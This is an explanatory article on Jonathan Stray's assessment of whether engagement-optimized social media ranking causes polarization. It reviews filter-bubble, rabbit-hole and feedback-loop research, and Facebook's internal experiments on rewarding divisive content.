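# Jonathan Stray on whether engagement optimization causes polarization

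## The claim that engagement ranking polarizes people, and Stray's part in the debate

Social media companies use software called recommender systems to choose which posts each user sees, and in what order. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which is the chance that the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Critics have worried about personalized filters since the mid-1990s. By 2021, a sharper complaint that ranking by engagement turns citizens against each other had reached the US Congress.

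Jonathan Stray, a journalist and computer scientist, is a senior scientist at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He studies how ranking algorithms affect political conflict and how to design better ones. Most recently, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings on real users' feeds in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Stray thinks the popular story about algorithms and polarization is mostly wrong, and that the industry's rebuttal is wrong too.

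### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms keep their algorithms secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the common design from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaks. A large platform starts with everything it could show, often millions of items. Automated moderation removes some of them, and a quick first pass cuts the rest to about 500 candidates. A more complex model then scores each candidate for the individual user. A last pass adjusts the order so that similar posts don't fill the top of the feed.

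"Optimizing for engagement" refers to the scoring step. Machine learning models estimate, from past behavior, the probability that the user will like the post, comment on it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. It has two posts to place in one user's feed, a cousin's photo of a new puppy and a stranger's angry attack on a senator.

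| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Attack on senator | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.50 |

The attack ranks first, even though the user is three times as likely to like the puppy photo. If comments and shares had no weight, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.30 to the attack's 0.10.

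Stray adds two qualifications. The first is that engagement does carry some information about what people value. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that Stray co-wrote after a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, cites a long-running Twitter test in which users with a chronological feed, which isn't ranked by engagement, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But that measures use, and people use plenty of things they don't value. Engagement is also ambiguous. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress. When YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone in 2012 and added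 watch time, clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back over the long run, so some of those clicks had been a poor guide to what people valued.

The other qualification is that no large platform has ranked by engagement alone since roughly 2014 or 2015, by Stray's estimate. Platforms now add terms for quality, survey answers and much else. If the invented platform above also subtracted 3 times the probability that a post is low-quality, and put that probability at 0.02 for the puppy and 0.30 for the attack, the scores would become 0.64 and 0.60, and the puppy would rank higher. Real formulas can have hundreds of such terms. But the number of terms doesn't show how much each one matters, and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who often writes with Stray, insisted in the same interview that engagement still dominates. "Engagement-based ranking" is therefore a fair name, as long as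 nobody takes it to mean that platforms rank by clicks alone.

### What polarization means here

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, distinguish two kinds of polarization that people often conflate. Issue polarization is the distance between political sides on policy. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. Two neighbors can disagree about abortion and still get along, or agree on most policies and loathe each other because they support different parties.

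Affective polarization is usually measured with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Stray estimated in 2021 that affective polarization in the United States had been growing by about half a point a year for a few decades. At that slow rate, any experiment lasting a few weeks would have to detect a very small change.

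Stray worries much more about the dislike than the disagreement because of his reading of the peacebuilding literature. He, Iyer and Puig Larrauri use "destructive conflict" for fights between sides that see each other as enemies, and "constructive conflict" for disagreement about issues between people who still recognize each other's dignity. They draw on the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who observed in 1969 that destructive conflict tends to continue after its causes are gone. Each side turns from persuasion to threats, and its conciliatory leaders lose influence to its militant ones.

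Stray argues that societies change through conflict and often need it to get justice, so platforms shouldn't simply aim for less of it. Voting is itself a nonviolent form of conflict. He and his co-authors call suppressing all conflict "authoritarian pacification", and they don't think a platform has, or should have, the power to judge which side deserves its support. They want platforms to reward better ways of fighting, an approach peacebuilders call conflict transformation, as opposed to conflict resolution.

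In an interview titled *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix 2021), Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix suggested to Stray that polarization might be the wrong worry in a country where a mob had just stormed the Capitol and where people of color bear much of the harm. Stray accepted most of the premise, but replied that a functioning democracy needs peace as well as justice, and that somebody has to hear the different concerns of nearly half the country. He deliberately did not address whether the two sides' grievances are equally sound. A mediator can leave that question open, but doing so is harder for a platform that uses the feeling thermometer as its yardstick, because prejudice and a justified fear of the other party can produce the same cold rating.

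### Four claims in one sentence

"Engagement optimization causes polarization" can mean at least four things:

1. It narrows what people see, so that they mostly meet views they already hold (the "filter bubble").
2. It pulls people toward extremes in a loop, as recommendations shape tastes and tastes shape the next recommendations (the "rabbit hole").
3. It rewards those who produce divisive content with a bigger audience, so they produce more of it.
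4. It explains why whole countries have become more polarized.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A feed might show plenty of posts from both parties but favor each party's nastiest, which rewards hostility without narrowing what people see. A feedback loop might affect a few thousand vulnerable people without changing the national average. Feeds might make a country's polarization somewhat worse even if cable television and party strategy are the main causes.

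The claims also call for different evidence. Researchers can check for narrowing by counting what appears in people's feeds. To test the claim about rewards, they have to study the people who write the posts. Changing one reader's feed for three months won't tell them much about this, because politicians go on posting for everyone else. Stray defends only the claim about rewards. He finds the evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes weak and doubts the claim about whole countries.

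### The critics

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021 with a large cache of internal documents, made the best-known case against the algorithm. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had created "a system that amplifies division, extremism, and polarization". She explained, according to the official hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Kids Online*, that a post which provokes an extreme reaction is more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare, so Facebook shows it to more people. She also described a nonpolitical rabbit hole in which Instagram could lead a child from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia, and said Facebook's staff had confirmed this by re-creating the path. She blamed engagement-based ranking for pulling families apart and fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia.

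Haugen's opponents tend to remember only her sweeping claims. Two months later, in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), she conceded to a House subcommittee that Facebook "may not cause all of these problems", but maintained that it had made them worse. She had already made the argument about rewards in the Senate hearing, transcribed in CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), where she said that publishers such as BuzzFeed had complained to Facebook that their most successful posts were among those they were most ashamed of. Stray relies on the same kind of testimony, and he is much closer to Haugen than a simple contrast between believers and skeptics would suggest.

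Tristan Harris, a former Google employee associated with the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, argues more broadly that companies that make money from attention do damage throughout society. When an interviewer asked him why other countries weren't polarizing as well, Harris replied that the process is self-reinforcing, so polarization will rise only in countries where it is already high. This answer preserves the fourth claim, but it implies that something else first divided those countries.

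Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, singled out that exchange in 2021 as a rare case of Harris answering the question. Shah had gone through the most widely read arguments against recommender systems and complained that there were no good arguments for common worries about addiction and filter bubbles. When the interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp also had bad effects without a recommender, Harris treated this as further support for his view. Shah said he didn't know whether recommenders are harmful. He thought their scale could make them worth working on, and he gave Stray's 2021 paper as an example of work he liked. He also thought that experts on recommenders had probably come to the subject because of the bad arguments, so their continued concern was not much evidence.

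### The defenders

In April 2022, Meta responded to an article in *The Atlantic* in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed social media for much of America's political dysfunction. Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, wrote in *What the Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy and Daily Life* that the evidence does not support the idea that Facebook is the primary cause of polarization. She cited a study of nine countries over 40 years, which found that polarization was rising in some countries before Facebook existed and fell in others as Facebook spread. She acknowledged that Haidt had a point about design and the strident tone of some online discussion.

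The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, went further in *New Evidence Shows Blaming Social Media for Political Polarization Is Misguided* (2023). It took four new studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election as a sign that algorithms were "convenient scapegoats", and warned that regulating them on the premise that they polarize people would probably harm consumers. Reason's *Do Social Media Algorithms Polarize Us?* (2023) cited the same four studies to argue against Haugen by name.

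Stray agrees with Raychoudhury about the word "primary", but people go wrong when they drop it, because a secondary cause can still do harm worth preventing. ITIF moves from "not a primary factor" to "little evidence that they are to blame" without arguing for the step. It also confuses claims about what people see with claims about what they think. It cites an experiment in which a chronological feed left political attitudes unchanged as evidence that algorithms don't create filter bubbles, but a filter bubble is a matter of what people see, and their attitudes could stay the same whether or not they were in one.

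Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also read the election studies as good news for the platforms. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri answered that the studies measured short-term effects on average people, whereas conflict escalates over years, through the incentives of those who post and often through especially vulnerable individuals. Their answer is reasonable, but the harm it alleges is very hard to test with experiments.

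### Stray's verdict in 2021, and what he thought before

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) concluded that social media did not appear to be "a primary driver of polarization at the country level", but that it could still be a useful place to intervene in societies that are already divided. He gave Hendrix two main reasons for doubting that it was a primary driver. Polarization in the United States had grown fastest among older people, who use the internet least, and many rich countries with heavy social media use had not become more polarized. Experiments in which people gave up Facebook had opposite results in the United States and in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

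Changing the ranking could reduce polarization even if ranking didn't cause it. Stray called the question of blame "maybe only an intellectually interesting question", because if today's companies went bankrupt, new ones would replace them tomorrow. Still, if ranking adds little to polarization, changing it may not help much, and Stray was less confident here than his abstract might suggest. He told Hendrix that he doubted almost any specific proposal would work, including showing people civil posts from the other side, since as far as he knew nobody had tested one at scale. In 2021 the "useful place to intervene" was a sensible hunch, and he wanted platforms to start by measuring polarization among their users. Three years later Cunningham and colleagues, including Stray, reported that ranking changes seldom move polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

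He had raised these doubts as early as 2012, in Nieman Lab's *Are we stuck in filter bubbles?*, where he called the filter bubble a fabulous topic of debate but questioned the idea. Anyone who hoped to cure polarization by bursting bubbles, he wrote, had to believe that bubbles cause or enable political segregation, that exposure to opposing views reduces extremism, and that no more direct remedy exists. He asked for experiments and held up one by Facebook's researchers as a model. Drawing on 250 million users, they had hidden certain links from a control group to separate the feed's influence from people's existing tastes. Most of the sharing that the feed prompted involved links from distant acquaintances, which is not what one would expect if the bubble were tightening.

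Stray came closest to a different view in January 2021, when he described recommender algorithms in Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* as "implicated in problems like addiction, depression, and polarization", but "implicated" commits him to very little. Shah's suspicion about experts does not fit Stray well, because Stray was doubting the popular argument nine years before he published his verdict on it. His aim did change over that time. In 2012 he wanted filters that would introduce readers to unfamiliar subjects, such as Polish cinema and the environmental effects of bees, and by 2021 he was asking whether a feed could help people have better arguments.

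## Filter bubbles and rabbit holes: why Stray finds the evidence weak

People have worried since at least the 1950s that mass media would confirm what their audiences already believed. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) traces the worry from Joseph Klapper, who called mass communication an "agent of reinforcement", to Nicholas Negroponte's idea of a personalized newspaper, the "Daily Me". People adopted new terms for this worry in the internet era. Cass Sunstein popularized "echo chamber" in 2001, for a setting in which people mostly hear from others who agree with them. Eli Pariser popularized "filter bubble" in 2011, and blamed algorithms for narrowing what people see. "Rabbit hole", a phrase from *Alice in Wonderland*, meant an online investigation in the 1990s and later came to mean a chain of increasingly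 extreme recommendations.

People can build an echo chamber without any algorithm, by choosing their friends and newspapers. A rabbit hole requires movement toward more extreme content, so a feed that shows someone the same mild party-line articles for ten years is a filter bubble but not a rabbit hole.

### The case against filter bubbles

In 2021 Stray told Hendrix that the filter bubble was a very plausible idea that "seems to be false". He said several studies had found that news chosen by algorithms was no less ideologically diverse than news chosen by people. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri later added that social media has broadened the range of information most users see.

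The best evidence against this premise comes from a field experiment on Facebook. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered people subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets and recorded which posts then appeared in their feeds. People saw substantially fewer posts from the outlets they subscribed to when those outlets were from the other political side than when they were from their own. Levy calls this a filter bubble, and it fits most definitions of one. However, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites a result from the 2020 election studies in which Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did, though a feed with less politics of every kind would produce the same result. So Facebook's algorithm does some filtering by viewpoint, but turning it off may not give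 people a more balanced feed, since they have already chosen whom to follow.

Stray also said, too strongly, that people who get most of their news from social media are no more polarized than others. Two years later, he, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cited systematic reviews that found a positive correlation between social media use and polarization, though they noted that a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

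His argument from age has a firmer source. If the internet were the main cause of polarization, the groups that use it most should have polarized most. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined eight measures of polarization among American adults into an index. The index and seven of the eight measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. The data cover 1996 to 2016, according to Brown University (2017), where Shapiro then taught.

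Shapiro said in an earlier Brown University release that the findings "don't rule out" some role for the internet. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists wrote that the internet might polarize the young, and that media outlets and politicians might respond with more extreme positions, which then reach the old. They thought this spillover would have to be quite large to make the internet the primary driver. But it is close to the mechanism Stray believes in. If feeds reward politicians for attacking each other, a retired person who has never opened Facebook can watch the attacks on television. The age pattern is therefore much stronger evidence against filter bubbles, which affect the person inside them, than against the claim about rewards.

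Comparing age groups also hides differences between individuals. The older Americans who polarized most might have been the ones who spent the most time online. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani warn about this mistake, the ecological fallacy, in other researchers' comparisons of internet use and political hostility across regions.

Stray's last argument was that plenty of rich countries use social media heavily without growing more polarized. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2020) was the main source for this at the time, and Meta's head of research would also cite it. That version compared nine countries. In the published version, which covers twelve, affective polarization rose most in the United States, where the gap between warmth toward one's own party and toward the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. It rose less in five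 countries and fell in six.

But those are trends over four decades, and Facebook existed for less than half of that time. When the economists looked only at the years after 2000, the estimated trend was upward in every country except Britain and Germany, which reduces Stray's "plenty of countries" to two out of twelve. The comparison still gives little support to the opposite view, because polarization did not rise faster in countries where online news use grew more. Public polarization was much more closely correlated with polarization among politicians than with online news use. Nobody can get a causal estimate from twelve countries whose survey questions differ. A country might become less polarized for other reasons even while its feeds increase polarization.

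### Why more exposure to the other side is a weak remedy

If bubbles cause polarization, showing people the other side should reduce it. Levy's experiment tested this too. More than 37,000 American Facebook users completed a first survey in early 2018, and Levy offered those in the two treatment groups subscriptions to up to four outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News. About half of them accepted at least one. Nobody paid them to subscribe or to read anything. About two months later, 17,635 people from the whole sample answered a second survey.

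The gap on the feeling thermometer was 0.96 points smaller for people who had subscribed to outlets from the other side than for people who had subscribed to agreeable outlets. Among everyone who was offered a subscription, whether or not they accepted, the difference was 0.58 points. Their opinions on political issues did not detectably change.

Stray described this to Hendrix as a drop of one point, "real, but it's not large". But by Levy's figures the American gap grew by between 3.83 and 10.52 points from 1996 to 2016, so a one-point drop reversed between a tenth and a quarter of twenty years' growth, at least for two months. Interventions designed to reduce polarization have larger effects, averaging 5.4 points in a meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper. Their own rankings moved the thermometer by 1.5 points, close to what Levy got by offering subscriptions.

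Exposure to opposing views can also backfire. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues reported an experiment that paid Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats moved slightly to the left, but too little to rule out chance. This doesn't directly contradict Levy, who found an improvement in feelings about the parties, because Bail's team measured positions on issues. But it does make exposure risky to prescribe for everyone.

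Stray's explanation is that the kind of contact matters more than the amount. A meta-analysis of about 500 studies found that contact between groups reduces prejudice, and does so more effectively when people cooperate as equals toward common goals in a setting whose norms support the contact. An argument in the comments under a news story meets none of these conditions. Stray liked the line "unmediated chat polarizes", which he had heard at a peacebuilding conference.

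Stray therefore proposed that platforms adapt the software they already use to detect toxic posts to select the most civil arguments from the other side. He had some evidence that tone spreads. When a news site places a constructive comment at the top of a thread, the comments below it improve, and a three-line notice about the rules on a Reddit science forum nearly halved the comments moderators had to delete. But those experiments measured how people wrote, not whether readers came to dislike their opponents less.

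### Do YouTube's recommendations lead to extremes?

The best-known version of the rabbit hole claim comes from Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in *The New York Times* in 2018 that YouTube led viewers from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants, and even from jogging to ultramarathons. Many researchers tried to check this with bots that watch a video, click a recommendation and repeat.

A bot that clicks at random picks extreme videos more often than a person who finds them unappealing. Suppose a page offers ten videos, one of them extreme. The bot picks the extreme one 10% of the time, while a person who finds it a tenth as appealing as each of the others picks it about 1% of the time. The gap then grows, because the recommender treats each click as a sign of interest and offers more of the same. For this reason, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, citing a 2023 paper by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues,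 say that studies using random clicking greatly overestimate the rabbit-hole effect.

They cite Brown and colleagues (2022) as an example of such a study, but it is a poor one. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, real people logged into their own YouTube accounts and followed instructions to click on, say, the second recommendation each time. The participants were not bots, though the objection still applies because they couldn't choose what to click. Brown and colleagues also didn't find much of a rabbit hole. The recommendations leaned only modestly toward each person's politics, and leaned slightly to the right for everybody.

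Most data on what people watch also give little support to the idea that recommendations lead people to extreme material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample of Americans. They found that people did not consume more extreme material on YouTube than on the rest of the web, and often reached political videos through links on other sites. In a later study, the same group built bots that copied real users' viewing histories. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations soon became moderate too. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them already.

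This evidence doesn't entirely rule out that YouTube led people to extreme content. A subscriber may have first found the channel through a recommendation. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the algorithm directed right-wing users toward extreme content, although the increase from one video to the next was small. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so Tufekci's claim might have been right when she made it.

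### Building a bubble on purpose

Most of these studies measure only what people watch. To test whether what people watch changes what they think, Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and controlled the recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. Some got a balanced set with two videos from each side, while others got a slanted set with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

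Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. The slant raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. The clearest shifts in opinion came in the third experiment, where conservatives moved to the right by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarization.

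The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

The usual figure of nearly 9,000 participants counts everyone the researchers recruited. After exclusions, the first three experiments used 6,044 of 7,851 people. A more serious weakness is that the slanted and balanced sets differed by only one video in four, so the researchers' description "heavy-handed" is hard to accept for those three experiments. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an evening of YouTube turns ordinary viewers into radicals.

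Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, did find an effect. They trained a news recommender on readers' ratings and had 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans each choose and read a handful of articles about migration. One group got articles that people with similar politics had liked, another got a half-and-half mix, and a control group got random articles. In both countries, the like-minded articles increased issue polarization among moderates. The regression results imply a shift of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation for someone at the exact political center. The effect seemed to fade among people with stronger views, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the conclusion that only moderates were affected is tentative.

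Affective polarization, the dislike of the other side that Stray worries about, did not rise in either country. The balanced version of the recommender reduced it among moderate Germans but increased it among the most extreme ones, which resembles the backfire Bail found. The recommender also had less control over what people read than its designers intended. Left-wing Germans read almost as many agreeable articles with the balanced version (2.82 out of five) as with the like-minded one (2.84), because they picked the agreeable articles out of the mix.

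### From metaphors to a feedback loop

Stray had earlier called the filter bubble false, but by April 2023 he, Thorburn and Bengani were calling the evidence "mixed" and the concepts "too muddied" to guide research. Pariser defined a filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us". A later definition requires a user's recommendations to become less diverse over time, so a feed that was narrow on the first day and stayed that way wouldn't qualify. Another describes groups who choose to talk among themselves, with no algorithm involved. Researchers who use different definitions can therefore seem to disagree even when they are all right. Later that year, with Iyer and Puig Larrauri, Stray said that filter bubbles are probably not driving polarization, at least for most users, which the evidence supports better than his earlier claim.

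Stray, Thorburn and Bengani proposed instead to study a feedback loop between three things that researchers can measure. What users engage with affects what the recommender shows them, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with. A narrow feed that changes nobody's mind would not count as a harmful loop.

**What people engage with affects what they see.** This link has the best support, since recommenders are designed to respond to behavior. Bots that watch partisan or weight-loss videos are shown more of them. It is also the only link that a platform's engineers directly control. Its strength varies because platforms limit some kinds of content.

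What people see usually has a small average effect on what they think. Political advertising changes few votes, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect on how people vote. Facebook once raised voter turnout with a message at the top of the feed, and in another experiment it altered the emotions in users' posts by changing what they saw. Many people also see little political news.

What people think affects what they engage with, but this effect, called selective exposure, is weak. People seek out information they agree with more than they avoid information they disagree with, and partisans often read the other side. In one study, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. They may have gone there to find things to be angry about, or followed a scornful link. In Liu's experiments, people chose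 videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

Evidence for each link in a loop doesn't show that the whole loop exists, because the studies may measure different things. One may measure the slant of recommended videos, another the effect of television on votes, and a third the number of days a week that people visit a news site. None of these results can serve as the input to the next. Even if the measures matched, the overall effect could be very weak if each link is weak.

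An invented example, which isn't Stray's, shows how weak. Suppose that every link has a strength of 0.3, that effects are linear, and that nothing carries over from one round to the next. Something pushes a user's engagement with partisan posts up by 1 unit. The feed becomes 0.3 units more partisan, the user's opinions move by 0.09, and engagement in the next round rises by

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

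After another round less than a thousandth of the original push is left. This loop is closed, but it does almost nothing.

Now let opinions persist. If the user keeps a fraction r of the previous shift in opinion, and the push recurs in every round, then

new shift = (r + 0.027) × old shift + 0.09

The shift levels off at about 0.09 when r = 0 and at about 1.23, over thirteen times as much, when r = 0.9. Most of that larger shift comes from repetition, since it would reach 0.9 even if opinions had no effect on engagement. If r is 0.973 or more, the shift never levels off in this simple model. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani point out that real loops must stop somewhere, because people have limited time, as well as friends and other sources of news. So the size of each link matters less than how long its effects last, and short experiments provide little evidence about how long they last.

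Their proposed test takes a video platform that might be pushing people toward violent extremism. Researchers would first train a classifier to score how extreme each video is. They would measure engagement as the chance that a user watches at least two minutes of a video on offer, given its score and its position on the page. They would measure what the platform shows by the average score of its recommendations, and what people think by a survey of sympathy for violent radicalization. Then they would run three experiments on real users, over perhaps six months:

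1. A browser extension secretly engages with extreme videos in the background, and researchers see how the recommendations change.
2. Researchers make the recommendations more or less extreme and survey users before and after. For ethical reasons they might only make them less extreme.
3. Researchers track whether the users whose views have softened now engage with less extreme videos.

The last step is the weakest. Those users have also spent months with a different feed, so they might click differently out of habit rather than because of their opinions. And if the milder feed doesn't change anyone's views, there is no change to track. But the design uses the same measures throughout the loop, and the three knew of no earlier study of recommenders that had done this with real users. The closest work they found, on "reinforcing spirals" between people's views and their choice of media, mostly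 concerned television, radio and newspapers, so it left out the recommender's response. Researchers at DeepMind had modeled the whole loop, but only in simulation.

### What averages can hide

Stray and his co-authors raise the main objection to their own skepticism. Nearly all of these studies report averages over short periods, which could miss serious harm from a recommender. If a recommender made one user in a hundred 20 points more hostile and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about a third of the effect that Levy detected with more than 17,000 people at follow-up. An essay from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) argues that most users are barely affected but that a small group is drawn in, and that this is enough to change a country's politics.

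Slow effects are just as hard to detect. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* roughly guesses that social media's total effect is 10 or 20 times what short Facebook experiments measure, because those experiments change one person's feed slightly and don't change what friends and family see. It still concludes, from other evidence, that the effect probably hasn't been huge.

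Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarize people. That seems right for the claim that YouTube radicalizes ordinary viewers in large numbers. It would be unfair to apply the same standard to the claim that it radicalizes a vulnerable few, because the researchers struggled to recruit even the participants they had and doubt that anyone could detect much smaller effects in a controlled experiment. Studies of people who commit extreme acts might help, but Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri note that online and offline influences usually act together in these people's lives, so even a detailed case history may not show what the recommender contributed.

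## Rewards for divisive content: where Stray sees real harm

Research on filter bubbles and rabbit holes mostly looks at people who read feeds. Stray's own complaint about engagement-based ranking is about the people who write for them. He, Iyer and Puig Larrauri made the argument in 2023, and it has three steps:

1. Divisive posts get more engagement than other posts, partly because people comment on and share things they object to.
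2. A platform that ranks by predicted engagement shows those posts to more people.
3. Publishers, politicians and celebrities who want an audience see what spreads and make more of it.

The third step distinguishes this from a filter bubble, which someone can leave by closing the app. Closing the app doesn't free them from a political culture in which candidates have learned that insults work. Divisive posts also reach people who were never on the platform. Peacebuilders in South Sudan found that hate speech from Facebook reached fighters at the front who had no internet access, because people they knew passed it on.

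There is much better evidence for the first two steps than for the third.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Most of the evidence that people adapt is self-reported. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor "meaningful social interactions" in its feed. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed. Facebook measured its success with a point system in which a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Ten long, angry comments therefore counted as much as 300 likes, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

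That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official that the most divisive content was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

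Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

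BuzzFeed and the political parties both had reasons to blame Facebook's algorithm. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and its traffic had just fallen by 13%. Parties that had become nastier would rather blame the algorithm than themselves. The new formula also didn't consistently help divisive publishers, since Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the same six months while ABC News lost 12%. These losses don't refute Peretti, because Facebook was cutting the reach of publishers in general, and a publisher with a shrinking audience may be especially tempted to post whatever still spreads.

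The complaints are still worth taking seriously, because they came from several countries and the people making them were admitting to something unflattering. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Iyer told Hendrix that he had heard similar complaints from many publishers when he worked at Meta. But nobody in these accounts measured how much the posts changed or compared them with posts by parties that didn't rely on Facebook.

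### What happened when Facebook changed the ranking

Facebook's own experiments are better evidence for the second step, because the company could change the formula and watch what spread. In the most important case, it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes an internal document confirming that Facebook removed "all weight" from those predictions. According to figures Stray and his co-authors cite, visits to the platform fell by 0.18%. Anger reactions fell by more than 50%, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined.

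This is strong evidence that the formula matters, but the drop in anger is hard to interpret. In a 2022 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Facebook said that putting less emphasis on comments and shares was an effective way to reduce political content. So anger may have fallen partly because people saw less politics, rather than because the politics they saw was more civil. That matters for Stray, who wants to improve political conflict rather than simply reduce it.

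*As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes a similar test that Facebook ran on posts about vaccines. Researchers ranked these posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. Those users saw nearly 12% less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more from health authorities. Stray and his co-authors also cite a 7% drop in negative interactions. But the test was mainly about accuracy, and a false claim about vaccines doesn't necessarily set one group against another.

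Other leaked experiments had similar results. Giving less weight to predicted reshares reduced the spread of inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence, and giving less weight to anger reactions reduced misinformation. The leaked documents cover a small sample of the experiments Facebook has run, and nearly all the public evidence of this kind comes from that company. Stray told Hendrix that two more platforms said at the 2024 workshop they were also dropping some engagement terms for political content, but he couldn't name them.

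In late 2021 Facebook went further and tried to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible. Techdirt reports that this backfired. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. About 60% of American users still thought Facebook was bad for politics. Stray's argument implies that platforms should stop rewarding angry comments, but not that they should demote political posts in general.

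Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was reluctant to accept even a small loss of engagement from changing the formula. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he was open to testing a broader limit on viral reshares in 2020 but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's interaction metric.

Stray thinks platforms may underestimate how much they gain from quality. His example is Facebook's 2019 "minimum integrity holdout," an experiment that removed the quality signals from the feed, including predictions of clickbait and authoritativeness. People who got this feed used Facebook less. Iyer said that quality signals reduced engagement at once and took two years to show a benefit, so it was hard to persuade managers to wait. But the holdout removed many signals together, so people may have used Facebook less because of clickbait, which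 annoys almost everyone. A platform could still lose users by demoting partisan attacks that some of them enjoy.

### Studies from outside the companies

Outside researchers have mostly had to work from public posts. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group roughly twice as often as posts about their own. This supports the first step, but it doesn't show what the algorithm adds, since people may have chosen to follow accounts that post this kind of content.

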